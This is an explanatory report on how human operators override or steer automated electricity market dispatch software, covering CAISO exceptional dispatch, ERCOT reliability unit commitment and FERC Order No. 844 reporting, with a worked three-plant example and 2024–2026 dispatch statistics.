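# Operator overrides and manual interventions in automated electricity market dispatch

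## How automated dispatch works and where operators can intervene

In a wholesale electricity market, power plants sell their output to utilities and other large buyers. Grids can store only part of the electricity people use, so production has to match demand at every moment. A system operator keeps the two in balance and manages the grid across a region. It usually also runs the software that selects which plants produce and calculates the price. Its control-room staff, called operators, supervise the software and can change its results. An operator intervention is any action they take to do so: starting a plant the software left off, rejecting a start it recommended, stopping an instruction before it goes out, or changing the software's inputs.

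About two-thirds of US electricity demand is in regions with an organised market of this kind, according to the *2024 Energy Primer* (2024) of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most of the country's wholesale power sales. American rules class the system operators as independent system operators (ISOs) or regional transmission organizations (RTOs). FERC has no jurisdiction over the markets of the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which the state's utility commission and legislature oversee.

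Central dispatch is older than electricity markets. In the earlier power pools, utilities handed control of their plants to a common operator and supplied data on running costs. Computers eventually took over the search for the cheapest combination of plants. PJM, now the largest American system operator, began as such a pool in 1927. After FERC opened the transmission grid to all sellers in 1996, owners' offers replaced cost data in much of the country, but the calculation stayed broadly the same.

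### From the day before to the next five minutes

Running a fleet of power plants takes two kinds of decision. Unit commitment, the decision to start a plant or keep it running, is made hours or a day ahead because a large steam plant needs hours to warm up. Dispatch sets how much each running plant must produce, and the software usually updates it every five minutes.

The sequence starts with the day-ahead market, where plant owners submit offers for each hour of the following day. American markets use three-part offers, as Ela, Chen and Gillain note in a tutorial on market design: one amount for starting the plant, one for keeping it running regardless of output, and a price for each megawatt-hour. The software picks the cheapest mix that meets demand, and the result is financially binding. A plant that sold 200 megawatt-hours for 3 p.m. and delivers 150 must settle the other 50 at the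 real-time price.

A reliability commitment follows the day-ahead market, because buyers in that market can purchase less electricity than the system operator expects people to use. The operator runs the commitment step again using its own forecast and adds plants where scheduled capacity looks insufficient. California calls this residual unit commitment, ERCOT calls it reliability unit commitment, and PJM has a Reliability Assessment and Commitment period. The aim is what the FERC primer calls "just enough capacity to ensure reliability", since a plant costs money once it is on, even if it turns out not to be needed.

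In real time, the software takes in new measurements and a short-range demand forecast every few minutes, recalculates, and sends each plant a new output level. Other programs plan a few hours ahead and can bring on plants that start quickly. By this stage, most of the expensive choices have already been made. Five-minute dispatch can raise or lower a running plant's output, but it cannot call on a plant that needed a start order hours earlier and did not get one, which is why many of the important interventions are commitments.

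### What the software minimises, and how a price comes out of it

The commitment software searches for the schedule with the lowest total production cost. Written out, it minimises

Σ (start-up cost × starts + hourly cost of staying on × hours on + offer price × megawatt-hours)

over all plants and all hours. "Cost" here means what the owners asked for in their offers, which may not be what they spend. In the five-minute run the on-or-off choices are mostly fixed, so the last term does nearly all the work.

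The schedule must satisfy many constraints. Production must equal demand plus the energy lost in the wires. Each plant must be either off or running between its minimum and maximum output. It can change output only so fast, and once started or stopped, it must stay on or off for a minimum time. Some capacity must be held in reserve. Ferris (2026), in *Markets and Pricing*, lists these constraints along with network limits and contingencies, which require the schedule to still work if a line or a plant fails. Network limits need care because operators can rarely steer alternating current down a chosen line. Power spreads over every available path, so the only way to relieve an overloaded line is usually to change which plants produce.

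In a simple example, demand is 500 MW for one hour. Plant A offers up to 300 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and plant B offers up to 300 MW at $40. Plant C, which is off, offers power at $70, charges $2,000 to start, and cannot run below 100 MW. The software runs A at its full 300 MW and B at 200 MW, for a production cost of $6,000 plus $8,000, or $14,000. It leaves C off because the first 100 megawatt-hours from C would cost $9,000 including the start, or $90 each, while B still has 100 MW to spare at $40.

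The price is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour. A has no capacity left, so that megawatt-hour would come from B, and the price is $40. A also receives $40, although it offered at $20.

Now suppose that a line carrying at most 250 MW connects A to the city, where B and all the customers are. A drops to 250 MW, B rises to 250 MW, and production costs $15,000. One more megawatt-hour still costs $40 in the city, but it would cost only $20 at A's end of the line, because A has spare capacity that the line cannot carry to the city. The cost of serving one more megawatt-hour at a particular point is called the locational price. *LMPs for (Technically-Inclined) Dummies* (Savitski, 2019) explains that customers pay the price where they take the energy and plants receive the price where they deliver it. The $20 difference is the congestion part of the price. On a real grid, energy losses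 add another part.

Dispatch software sometimes lets the flow on a transmission line exceed its limit. System operators assign each limit a transmission constraint penalty factor, the highest cost the software will incur to keep the flow under the limit. If the factor is $1,000, the software will adjust plants' output at a cost of up to $1,000 per megawatt of relief. If relief would cost more, it lets the flow exceed the limit. The choice of factor can therefore change prices considerably. FERC's Order No. 844, *Uplift Cost Allocation and Transparency in Markets Operated by Regional Transmission Organizations* (2018), describes this mechanism.

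### Plant C and the limits that the model lacks

In the example without the congested line, the area around C might need voltage support. Voltage on an alternating-current grid has to stay within a set range, and controlling it takes reactive power, a component of the flow that does no useful work for the customer but that FERC calls critical to operating such a grid. Reactive power travels poorly over distance, so if C is the only nearby plant that can supply it, C has to be on.

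The software in the example cannot reach that answer. Most commitment programs use a linearised model of the grid, the "DC approximation". In it, the flow on a line equals the line's susceptance (roughly, how readily it carries power) multiplied by the difference in phase angle between its two ends. That difference measures how far the voltage wave at one end runs ahead of the wave at the other. The equation doesn't include the height of the wave, which is the voltage level. Low voltage around C therefore violates no constraint in the model, and the program leaves C off unless its energy becomes worth buying.

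So an operator starts C, which must produce at least 100 MW, and B drops from 200 MW to 100 MW to make room. The $40 market price does not cover C's costs, so the system operator pays the shortfall as uplift, a payment outside the market price.

*Operator-Initiated Commitments in RTO and ISO Markets*, a 2014 paper by FERC staff, calls this kind of decision an operator-initiated commitment. It is a commitment that does not result from a plant clearing the day-ahead or real-time market "on the basis of economics" and is not a self-schedule, where the owner chooses to run the plant. Starting C meets this definition. The paper notes that the label does not imply an action was inappropriate or unnecessary, and it links these commitments to the difficulty of building every relevant physical and operational constraint into the market processes.

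Part of that difficulty is computational. The exact alternating-current equations are non-linear, and commitment already involves an on-or-off choice for every plant in every hour. According to the US National Academies, combining them would take either far more computing power or a new formulation of the problem. The Academies describe operators' out-of-market actions, which are instructions to plants that do not result from the market optimisation, as making up for the simplification. The same gap exists in at least one teaching simulator. A lecture from Texas A&M University (2025) lists voltage limits among its constraints but notes that the course's simulator does not yet implement them.

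People check voltage alongside the optimisation. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 958* (2020) describes an hourly routine in which an operator studies the network four hours ahead, so the 01:00 study covers 05:00. If the study shows a voltage problem, the operator checks a spreadsheet of known issues. If the problem is not listed, the operator refers it, with a possible fix, to the colleague responsible for transmission security. One desk is mainly responsible for these studies, and a second keeps the procedure as a backup.

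Engineers can also give the software a proxy for the true requirement. Eldridge (2020), in slides on the Midwestern system operator MISO, describes a fixed limit on the combined flow on the lines into a pocket of demand. When imports reach the limit, the program has to run a plant inside the pocket, and the local price reflects the need. The proxy is crude because the true requirement changes with which lines and plants are in service, and engineers still have to calculate the limit in a separate study.

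It is unclear how far better software could shrink the operators' role. In a November 2015 order, FERC described its ideal as a market in which no commitments are needed beyond those the market itself schedules. Research has moved in that direction. *Grid Optimization Competition Challenge 3 Problem Formulation* (Holzer, Coffrin and colleagues, 2023) includes voltage and reactive power in the optimisation for a contest run by the US Energy Department, and FERC was still convening technical conferences on improved market software in June 2026 (FERC, 2026). There are two reasons to doubt that interventions will disappear. First, FERC (2015) observed that similar technical limits hamper commitment at traditional utilities that run no market, so the problem does not come from market design. Second, operators sometimes intervene because of something the model did not include when it ran, such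 as a line that tripped two minutes ago or an experienced operator's doubts about a forecast.

### Five points of intervention

For a December 2014 workshop, FERC's *Price Formation in Energy and Ancillary Services Markets* (2014) divided operator actions into out-of-market commitments and adjustments to market inputs. They can be divided more finely by tracing the dispatch calculation from its data to the power plant, which gives five points where a person can intervene.

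Operators can intervene earliest by changing the software's input data. With a load adjustment, they raise or lower the demand that the software must meet. If an operator in the three-plant market adds 150 MW for the commitment run, demand becomes 650 MW. A and B together can supply only 600 MW, so the software starts C automatically. When demand returns to the true figure of 500 MW for the five-minute dispatch, C is already running. Operators can also change how the software treats grid limits. Potomac Economics, a firm that monitors several American markets for competition and efficiency, told FERC that it had seen system operators raise penalty factors in real time when an overload worried them more than usual, and lower them to hold back the congestion price. XO Energy, another commenter in the same proceeding, pointed to the percentage of a line's thermal limit at which the software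 begins to control the flow. Lowering that percentage reduces the line capacity available to the optimisation.

Operators can also intervene where the software only recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. PJM told FERC that it had no automated commitments. Its programs suggest plants, and its operators do further analysis before committing any of them. New York's dispatch software can evaluate idle plants able to respond within ten minutes, but an operator must act before one starts. In ERCOT's reliability unit commitment, software recommends extra plants and operators decide which to commit.

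Demand ten minutes from now is uncertain, so a control room may have the program solve the same interval for demand of 480, 500 and 520 MW and let the operator approve one of the schedules. Each schedule is the cheapest for its assumed demand, so the operator is choosing which assumption to use. In the example, that choice sets plant B's output between 180 and 220 MW.

Operators can also block a dispatch instruction before it is sent. For example, if a faulty meter makes a line look overloaded, the software might generate an instruction for plant A to reduce its output from 300 MW to 150 MW. An operator who recognises the bad reading can stop that instruction from going out. Blocking it does not create a replacement schedule, and the plant will generally stay at its previous level until it receives a usable instruction.

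Last, an operator can instruct a plant directly, as when starting C. The California ISO calls this exceptional dispatch, and told FERC that it uses these instructions for problems that the constraints in its market model cannot address. The software then takes C's 100 MW as given and still finds the cheapest way to supply the other 400 MW.

Different interventions can have the same result. C ends up running at 100 MW whether an operator orders it to start or adds 150 MW to the demand figure. The two actions leave quite different records, which matters to anyone trying to count interventions.

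### What operators may do, how often they act, and how much it changes

Operators' authority over an automated dispatch system can mean that they are allowed to intervene, that they regularly do so, or that their interventions change the outcome. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

Tariffs (the rulebooks that American system operators file with FERC) and control-room procedures set out what operators are permitted to do. They establish that an operator may start plant C and on what grounds, but not whether anyone did so last year. At the time of Order No. 844, the California ISO said it could not temporarily change its penalty factors, while MISO's tariff spelled out how to do so. MISO's operators therefore had authority that California's lacked, but the tariff does not show how often they used it.

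Measuring how often operators intervene requires logs and counts. Order No. 844 requires each system operator under FERC's jurisdiction to publish a monthly list of operator-initiated commitments with the size, zone, reason and start time of each. The reason categories must include at least system-wide capacity, constraint management and voltage support. FERC accepted PJM's version of the rules, effective 1 January 2019. Before the order, some system operators gave no reasons or locations for these commitments, and the California ISO said it compiled its own reports by hand from operators' logs.

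FERC changed the definition of the commitments to be listed between its proposal and its final rule. The proposal followed the staff's 2014 wording. MISO objected that programs that look a few hours ahead do consider cost, so nobody could tell whether their commitments had cleared "on the basis of economics". The final rule covers any commitment made after the day-ahead market, "whether manual or automated", for a reason other than minimising total production cost. FERC expected the new wording to reduce the number of reported commitments.

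That definition covers commitments that depart from least cost, whether or not a person chose them. A plant that an automated process commits for voltage belongs on the list even if nobody intervenes, while a cost-minimising commitment that a PJM operator studies and approves does not, though a person made the final decision. If the operator rejects a suggestion, there is no commitment to report. Power suppliers asked FERC to include load adjustments, which they called load biasing, but FERC replied that other operator actions were beyond the scope of the proceeding. A plant like plant C, started because somebody added 150 MW to demand, could therefore look like an ordinary market commitment. XO Energy complained of substantial operator discretion inside the day-ahead market too, which the reporting requirement does not cover. The monthly lists are good evidence of how often system operators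 commit plants for needs outside the cost calculation, but they undercount how often people overrule or steer the software by an unknown amount.

The reports' standard measure of size is the plant's upper operating limit, which can exceed its actual output. If C could produce 250 MW, the reports would list it at 250 MW even though it ran at 100 MW.

To measure the effect of an intervention, an analyst has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For plant C, the analyst can solve the hour again without the operator's order, which puts A at 300 MW and B at 200 MW. That schedule is cheaper but would have left the voltage too low, so the difference in cost mostly reflects a voltage requirement that the model omitted, rather than human error. The effect of rejecting a recommendation is harder to measure, because the analyst has to estimate what would have happened had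 the plant started, including how prices and the next run of the software would have responded.

The number of interventions also doesn't measure their effect on price. If demand in the three-plant market were 500 MW all year and operators added 50 MW in every hour, a log would contain 8,760 interventions. Each would raise B's instruction by 50 MW, but the price would stay at $40.

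## What tariffs and operating procedures allow operators to do

The California ISO (CAISO) sets out its rules for manual instructions, called exceptional dispatches, in Operating Procedure 2330, *Real-Time Exceptional Dispatch* (2025). These instructions can start or stop a plant, or raise or lower its output. To start a plant, an operator has to match the need to one of twenty grounds in the procedure. Version 15 took effect on 18 December 2025.

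The legal authority for manual interventions comes from section 34.11 of the California ISO (CAISO) *Fifth Replacement Electronic Tariff* (2026). CAISO can rewrite an operating procedure on its own, but it has to file tariff changes with FERC.

### Twenty grounds for an exceptional dispatch

The procedure gives the grounds as a plain numbered list. They fall roughly into five groups, with some overlap.

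| Group | Grounds | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 5 | An actual or imminent system emergency; too much generation; restarting the grid after a blackout; starting slow plants held in a strategic reserve |
| Limits the model lacks | 4 | Voltage support; wrong or missing network data; late schedule changes by holders of older transmission rights; switching a pumped-storage plant between pumping and generating |
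| Software too slow or failed | 5 | Threats the real-time market cannot fix in time; a market disruption; reversing a day-ahead start that no longer makes sense; keeping a slow-starting plant on overnight |
| Testing | 5 | Tests of maximum output, reserves, new plants and plants returning from repairs |
| Battery charge | 1 | Charging batteries, or holding their charge, before a difficult peak |

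CAISO's *Exceptional Dispatch Instruction Type Codes* (2024) lists the codes operators use to record their reasons for exceptional dispatches. The emergency code applies when a plant or line trips, when a gas shortage limits how much a plant can burn, or when a fire causes problems that the market cannot model. It also covers doubts about the demand forecast, but only as a reason to commit a plant. An operator who started plant C to control voltage would normally use the code for transmission modelling limits, which also covers problems caused by line maintenance.

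Operators issue some exceptional dispatches because of mundane software limits. In its report on exceptional dispatches for October 2022, CAISO explained that its software did not handle commitments spanning several days. For example, a plant that must stay off for 24 hours after it stops might have one schedule ending at 22:00 and the next starting at 06:00. It cannot shut down for the eight hours in between, so an operator has to order it to keep running. CAISO was still reporting such instructions in January 2024.

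The overnight ground for intervening dates from May 2025. CAISO gives the example of a slow-starting plant that is due to stop around midnight and restart at 07:00, and that must stay off for at least seven hours once stopped. If the real-time market keeps it on a little past midnight because its energy is cheap, the plant can no longer stop and be back by 07:00, so it has to run all night, possibly at a loss. To prevent this, the real-time software now treats the midnight shutdown as fixed, and an operator who needs the plant overnight has to order it to stay on.

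The software can also fail outright. CAISO's 2018 draft tariff language listed options for that case, including suspending the market and copying the previous day's bids, setting administrative prices, and running plants by exceptional dispatch.

Testing accounts for a quarter of the grounds for exceptional dispatch. Operators who issue a dispatch for testing aren't rejecting the software's plan for meeting demand, so a count of human overrides should exclude these dispatches.

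Section 34.11 of the CAISO tariff does not mention battery charge, and CAISO files instructions about it under the emergency code, which rests on the tariff's general power to prevent threats to reliability. One of the twenty grounds for using that power covers "any system conditions" for which the real-time market is too slow or unable to restore reliable operation in time. It is hard to think of a real reliability problem that would fit none of the twenty, so the list does more to classify interventions than to restrict them. For conditions that the market cannot handle in time, the tariff uses "shall" instead of "may", so the system operator has a duty to dispatch plants manually.

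### One instruction from start to finish

Suppose plant C is in California, and a study at noon shows that voltage around it will be too low from 18:00.

The generation dispatcher and the manager on duty review the day-ahead results once they are out and can commit any plant that reliability requires but the market did not commit. A revision by CAISO (2026), effective 1 May, removed the market operator from this review and otherwise made only minor edits.

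If the problem comes from plants that have deviated from their instructed output, the dispatcher first orders them to return to it. CAISO does not count such an order as an exceptional dispatch, even though a person issues it.

If C can start within 60 minutes and the need is not immediate, the dispatcher must wait for the hour-ahead and real-time market runs, which may start C without intervention. If C needs five hours to start, the dispatcher can act at noon because there is no time to wait.

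Only one plant can meet the voltage need around C. When several plants could meet a need, operators first consider those already required to offer into the market, mostly plants that utilities have paid in advance to be available. They choose among these based on the size of the need, the cost, and how much each plant would help. If none is available and time permits, operators discuss with operations management whether to commit a plant that has no such obligation. If the need is urgent, they can commit one immediately, and the plant may then qualify for a capacity payment on top of its energy revenue.

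The dispatcher sends the instruction to the plant by telephone, mainly in emergencies, or electronically. For a telephone order, the dispatcher calls the scheduling coordinator, the company that represents the plant in the market, and reads a short script with the output level and start time. The coordinator must follow the order immediately after confirming it. If the end time isn't known yet, the dispatcher can give it in a later call. In less urgent cases, the dispatcher enters the instruction in the market software, which sends it through the normal electronic channel, and a courtesy call is optional.

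Operators also enter telephone orders into the software. Under the CAISO tariff, an exceptional dispatch cannot set the locational price, but it can affect the price indirectly because plant C's 100 MW reduces what the other plants have to supply.

The dispatcher also records a reason code and a duration, which is either the time the grid needs the plant or the plant's registered minimum running time, whichever is longer. If the voltage problem lasts two hours and C has to run for at least eight, the record shows an eight-hour exceptional dispatch. CAISO does this so that the plant recovers its start-up costs, but total recorded hours therefore overstate the hours the grid needed the plants.

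When the need ends, the dispatcher tells the coordinator to resume following the market's instructions and updates the end time. Operators can correct the entry in the market software until seven days after the trading day (T+7), and must log what they changed. Later corrections go into a separate log.

Operators have some discretion in choosing a reason code. CAISO has a code for ramping capacity, the ability to raise output quickly, but it also tells operators to use "software limitation" when they dispatch one plant to preserve the ramping capacity of others. The choice can affect payment because an instruction coded as a software limitation cannot lead to a capacity payment. In July 2023, CAISO also moved battery-charge instructions from the ramping capacity code to the emergency code, so a chart of "emergency" dispatches across that date could show a jump even if operators had not changed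 their behaviour.

### Who has to approve

At CAISO, the manager of balancing authority operations, called the shift manager until 2023, makes the final decision on which exceptional dispatches the grid requires, so the decision is normally made in the control room.

In real time, California ISO operators may take whatever timely action reliable operation requires, including cutting firm demand, "without obtaining approval from higher-level personnel". The ISO's executives have delegated this authority to them. Firm demand belongs to customers who have not agreed to interruptions, so cutting it can mean blacking out neighbourhoods. In an emergency, a dispatcher may also skip the usual consultation about plants that have no obligation to offer.

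When offers run out, the California ISO's real-time market cuts schedules in a set order, with some exports ranked above others. The ISO's tariff lets operators override that order where reliability requires it. The ISO can also cut lower-priority exports "at its sole discretion" before any energy emergency begins.

An older version of another part of the tariff, CAISO's *Fifth Replacement Electronic Tariff* (2017), let the control centre take any protective action it considered necessary, provided the action was consistent with good utility practice. Roughly, an action meets this industry standard if a competent utility could have thought it reasonable on the facts known at the time, even if it turned out to be a mistake made in good faith.

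Most of the firm limits concern how operators use their authority. They must use effective bids, to the extent possible, before turning to plants that submitted none. They must consider start-up and running costs when they commit contracted capacity, except for some tests. CAISO must record the circumstances behind each exceptional dispatch, keep auditable records of its communications with coordinators, and publish reports. These requirements make operators explain a decision afterwards but don't let anyone stop it beforehand.

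### Texas and the national reliability standards

ERCOT's rules have a different legal basis. Texas law lets the state utility commission delegate the writing of reliability rules to ERCOT, and the commission has done so (Moore, 2026, *Texas Courts Constrain Any Appeal of ERCOT Board Action to Effectively Serial Motions for Reconsideration*). These rules are called protocols, and desk manuals give the control room steps for applying them.

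ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2035* (2026), effective 1 September 2026, sets out the current steps for reliability unit commitment. Each hour the software recommends plants to start, and an operator must approve the results by ten minutes to the hour. Before approving, the operator can change a plant's entry from "Commit" to blank, or from blank to "Commit" if the software missed a transmission problem such as low voltage. The operator can also reject the whole run. If a recommended plant could start later and still be on time, and nothing else makes the decision urgent, the operator is instructed to remove it and reconsider it in a later run.

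In California, the market process sends its own instructions unless operators intervene, whereas in ERCOT human approval is a normal step in the process. ERCOT's software displays a warning if the operator adds or removes a commitment without entering a reason, and "evaluate later" is one of the suggested reasons. ERCOT's records therefore include refusals, which the monthly lists that FERC requires elsewhere do not.

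Operators can remove a recommendation much more easily than they can stop a plant. ERCOT may decommit a plant only to solve a transmission problem that has no other solution or to keep the system reliable. Operators may cancel a commitment they have issued only if it was unintended. If the hourly software is unavailable, a procedure in ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 938* (2020) allows them to dispatch plants by hand.

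In emergencies, the Texas rules look much like California's. The shift supervisors' manual from ERCOT (2025) gives operators "clear decision-making authority" to act without delay, and they may cut firm demand without approval from above. But ERCOT must honour a limit that an owner has placed on equipment to protect it, even if an instruction conflicts with that limit.

The rules are similar because both system operators follow the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which apply in Texas even though FERC's market rules do not. NERC's TOP-001 standard requires the organisations that run the grid to act to maintain reliability, either directly or by issuing operating instructions. Operators therefore have a duty as well as the authority to intervene, and they would breach the standard if they let the grid fail because the software had recommended nothing.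 ERCOT cites TOP-001 at the start of its procedure for approving the hourly results.

Other NERC standards cover how operators use this authority. Under COM-002, ERCOT uses three-part communication, in which the operator gives an instruction, the recipient repeats it, and the operator confirms that the repetition was correct. An early version of the emergency standard, *EOP-011-1 Emergency Operations*, required plans for manual cuts in demand that operators control and can carry out fast enough to help. The plans also had to minimise overlap with automatic cuts. If operators have already disconnected the circuits that automatic relays would trip, the relays have less left to disconnect when frequency collapses.

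A note in ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) lets operators reorder the written steps, skip some or take additional actions in both normal and emergency conditions, so an operator who departs from the manual has not necessarily broken a rule.

### What system operators must publish, and the rule FERC dropped

FERC's Order No. 844 (2018) requires the system operators under FERC's jurisdiction to disclose more about their actions, but it did not change what operators may do. Each must publish a monthly list of operator-initiated commitments and two reports on uplift. One report gives the total uplift for each zone, by day and category. The other names each plant that received uplift and gives its total for the month.

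The original proposal would have required market operators to post each commitment online within four hours. The California ISO objected that its manual reporting could not meet that deadline and that traders could do little with the information so quickly. XO Energy replied that the data had to be in a database anyway, because payments depend on it, and that even a four-hour delay could make traders miss the chance to respond. FERC set the deadline at 30 days after the end of the month. It allowed 90 days for the report naming individual plants, to make it harder for competitors to work out a plant's offers while that information is still useful.

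The reports are difficult to combine. The list of commitments gives the reason for each commitment but need not name the plant or the overloaded line, partly because PJM and New England's system operator raised security concerns. The plant-level report lists the uplift paid to each named plant, without having to include the reason. In a zone with many plants, a reader could learn that operators committed 250 MW for voltage at 16:00 one day and that plant C received uplift that month, but not whether the two were connected.

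The order also covers only commitments. If an operator tells plant B, which is already running, to hold its output at 200 MW, the instruction counts as an exceptional dispatch in California but does not belong on the federal list. Neither count includes everything in the other.

FERC dropped a second proposal, which would have changed who pays for uplift. Some system operators charge companies for part of the real-time uplift based on their deviations, which are differences between what a company scheduled a day ahead and what it did in real time. FERC wanted system operators to charge only companies whose transactions could reasonably have caused the uplift. Brooks, who covered the order for the trade publication *RTO Insider*, wrote that system operators would have sorted deviations into "helping" and "harming" ones and charged companies for their net harm.

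Many commenters liked the principle but doubted that anyone could apply it. Exelon, a power company, cited the extreme cold of early 2014, when PJM called on expensive plants to keep the grid reliable. High prices drew imports from neighbouring regions, which pushed prices down and left the expensive plants short of their costs. The objection seems strong, because the imports would have counted as helping by adding supply when PJM needed it, yet they directly caused uplift. FERC withdrew the proposal and left the existing methods of allocating uplift costs in place.

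### Government orders to keep a plant available

Like operators, the US Secretary of Energy can keep a plant running when market results would have it shut down. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary order temporary generation or transmission after finding that an electricity emergency exists. In May 2025, the Department of Energy used it to keep J.H. Campbell, a Michigan coal plant, available to MISO just before its owner was due to retire it. More such orders followed in 2025 and 2026.

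These orders differ from operator interventions, although under both a plant may run that would otherwise have been off. A cabinet department issues the order, which applies for weeks or months and determines whether the plant stays available. The Campbell order directed MISO to use economic dispatch to keep costs down, so the software could still set the plant's output. If the owner of plant C wanted to close it and the department ordered it to stay open, C would remain among the plants that software and operators can choose from. A study of human control over dispatch should therefore not count every hour that a plant runs under a 202(c) order as an override.

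### Written rules and actual practice

Rulebooks define operators' formal authority and its limits, but they don't record how often operators use it. Operators may go decades without using their power to restart the grid after a total blackout, yet a minor software limitation can require them to issue instructions month after month.

Operators can also take actions that the written procedures do not yet cover. California's operators had batteries hold their charge during the 2022 heat wave, but CAISO did not add such instructions to Procedure 2330 until July 2023.

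## California's records of manual dispatch and blocked instructions

Exceptional dispatches supplied 0.41% of the electricity used in the California ISO's area in 2025, up from 0.34% in 2024. Both figures are from the *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) by the ISO's Department of Market Monitoring, an internal unit that reviews the performance of its markets.

All of the increase came from energy that the market would probably have bought anyway, so it doesn't show that operators overruled the software more often in 2025.

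Energy is also an imperfect measure of how much operators intervene. If they order a battery to hold its charge, the order adds nothing to the total. The total also includes energy from hours when a plant stays on only to complete its minimum running time.

### Three classes of manual energy

CAISO's market monitor sorts exceptional dispatch energy into three classes, which the three-plant market can illustrate. In that market, plant A offers power at $20 per megawatt-hour, B at $40 and C at $70, and the market price is $40.

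When an operator starts C, the 100 MW that C must produce once it is on counts as commitment energy. This class also includes orders that keep a plant running or put it into a particular configuration. For example, a gas plant with two turbines may be able to run on one or both, and each configuration has its own minimum output. Operators issue almost all of these orders after the day-ahead market, to meet requirements that the market's model does not cover. Commitment energy made up 59% of the total in 2025.

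If the operator then raises C to 150 MW, the extra 50 MW is out-of-sequence energy, because C's $70 offer is above the market price and the software would not have bought it. Out-of-sequence energy made up 13% of the total.

The other 28% was in-sequence energy, which costs less than the market price. If an operator orders A to produce 250 MW, all output above A's minimum is in-sequence, since the software would probably have bought it at $20 without the order.

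The classes are only a rough guide to what would have happened without the operators. The market price already reflects their actions. If starting C pushes the price down, some energy that the software would have bought at the old price can end up in the out-of-sequence class. The comparison also ignores limits on how quickly a plant can change its output, which might have kept the software from using a cheap offer. Commitment energy has no similar test, so C's minimum output counts in full even if the real-time market would have started C an hour later anyway.

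The monitor's report contains two figures for the growth of energy above minimum output in 2025, about 28% in the discussion of total volumes and about 145% a few pages later. Only the 145% figure is consistent with the other numbers. In the table, the 2025 total is set at 100, and the 2024 values are calculated from the growth rate of each class.

| Class of energy | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
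| Minimum output of committed plants | 69 | 59 | −15% |
| In-sequence | 11 | 28 | +157% |
| Out-of-sequence | 6 | 13 | +116% |
| Total | 86 | 100 | about +15% |

Energy above minimum output rises from 17 to 41 in the table, or roughly 145%. If it had grown by only 28%, the 2024 figure would have been 32, and the total would have fallen slightly instead of rising by about 15%.

In-sequence energy also accounts for the rise in exceptional dispatch's share of load. Without it, exceptional dispatch was about 0.30% of load in both years. Commitments, where operators most clearly add something the software left out, fell from about 80% of the total to 59%.

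### Reasons in the operators' logs

Commitment energy was high in the second and third quarters of 2025, and the monitor attributes most of it to voltage support, which plant C provides in the example.

Testing was the main reason for out-of-sequence energy in 2025, when the amount roughly doubled from 2024. Most of the growth came from new plants that had not yet begun commercial operation. These plants submitted no offers, so the monitor compared the market price with each plant's default energy bid, a cost-based figure that stands in for an offer. Unlike plant C, they had no expensive offer for the software to turn down.

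SunZia, a wind project in New Mexico, accounted for over 60% of in-sequence exceptional dispatch energy in the last quarter of 2025. The arrival of the 3.5 GW site helped California's wind output reach new records, according to the research firm Modo Energy (2026).

Exceptional dispatch averaged 190 MW in that quarter, up from about 83 MW a year earlier, the monitor reported in CAISO's *Q4 2025 Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). In-sequence energy made up 38% of the total, or 72 MW. SunZia therefore accounted for at least 43 MW, about two-fifths of the year-over-year increase.

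It makes sense that this energy counted as in-sequence, because the project can offer its power at negative prices and still earn federal tax credits for what it produces (GridLab, 2026). Such offers are below the market price most of the time. The monitor does not give the operators' reason for the SunZia instructions, but testing is plausible, since the project was entering service and operators were testing other wind plants in December. If the instructions were for testing, this energy does not belong in a count of overrides.

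The reason categories also overlap. The monitor has a voltage support category, but its transmission category also covers poor voltage, so an operator could reasonably log plant C's start under either. Because the published breakdown assigns each instruction to one reason, a shift from voltage to transmission between two quarters might reflect a change on the grid or in how operators fill in the log.

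### Monthly volumes up to May 2026

The California ISO also publishes its own monthly volumes. Each average in the table is the month's total divided by the number of hours in that month.

| Month | Exceptional dispatch (MWh) | Average (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 59,078 | 79 |
| September 2025 | 49,694 | 69 |
| October 2025 | 111,869 | 150 |
| November 2025 | 101,920 | 141 |
| December 2025 | 156,988 | 211 |
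| January 2026 | 156,062 | 210 |
| February 2026 | 136,833 | 204 |
| March 2026 | 134,011 | 180 |
| April 2026 | 85,761 | 119 |
| May 2026 | 99,720 | 134 |

Much of the variation comes from grid maintenance. CAISO (2025) attributed spikes on 6 September and 22 November to planned transmission outages. It also recorded spikes from 24 to 26 December.

Planned outages accounted for 68.5% of the volume in January 2026, compared with 15.9% for testing and 8.7% for voltage support, according to CAISO's *Section 10 Market Manual Adjustment* (2026). While a line is out, the grid may need extra output from plants in certain places, and the market software does not always model the outage.

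By March, planned outages made up 45.4% of the volume and testing 25.3% (CAISO, 2026). Total volume fell by 14% between January and March, or by 24% excluding tests. Using the totals to track how often operators step in would therefore miss a good part of the decline. CAISO (2026) reported a rise of about 14,000 MWh from April to May.

Software failures don't seem to drive the monthly totals. The ISO counts market disruptions, which are occasions when a run of the market fails. December had the highest volume in the table but only 8 disruptions, while CAISO (2026) counted 63 in April, when the volume was the lowest since September. Many disruptions come from the ISO's own software maintenance. Of the 20 that CAISO (2026) reported for February, 9 happened on one day because of a software patch.

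Failures lead to some exceptional dispatches. CAISO's *Market Update* (2026), the minutes of an August 2026 call, records that a market participant asked whether the ISO would resolve issues with exceptional dispatches that had followed missing market runs. Staff asked for the dates and plants and said they would review them.

The ISO and the monitor calculate their volumes differently. For the last quarter of 2025, the ISO's monthly totals average 168 MW, compared with the monitor's 190 MW. The ISO adds up the minimum output of committed plants and any increases or reductions that were uneconomic at the market price, so it leaves out in-sequence energy. But without in-sequence energy, the monitor's figure falls to about 118 MW, well below the ISO's. Orders to reduce output may explain some of this gap, since the monitor's three classes cover only energy that plants produce.

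Comparisons over longer periods are harder still. The monitor's quarterly estimates show that exceptional dispatch was at its highest level in three years at the end of 2025, though still under 1% of load. The monitor bases these estimates on market prices, offers and dispatch data. It has revised its method since its previous reports and warns that the results may differ from those published earlier. Any trend found by combining this year's percentages with those from old reports could therefore be partly due to the change in method.

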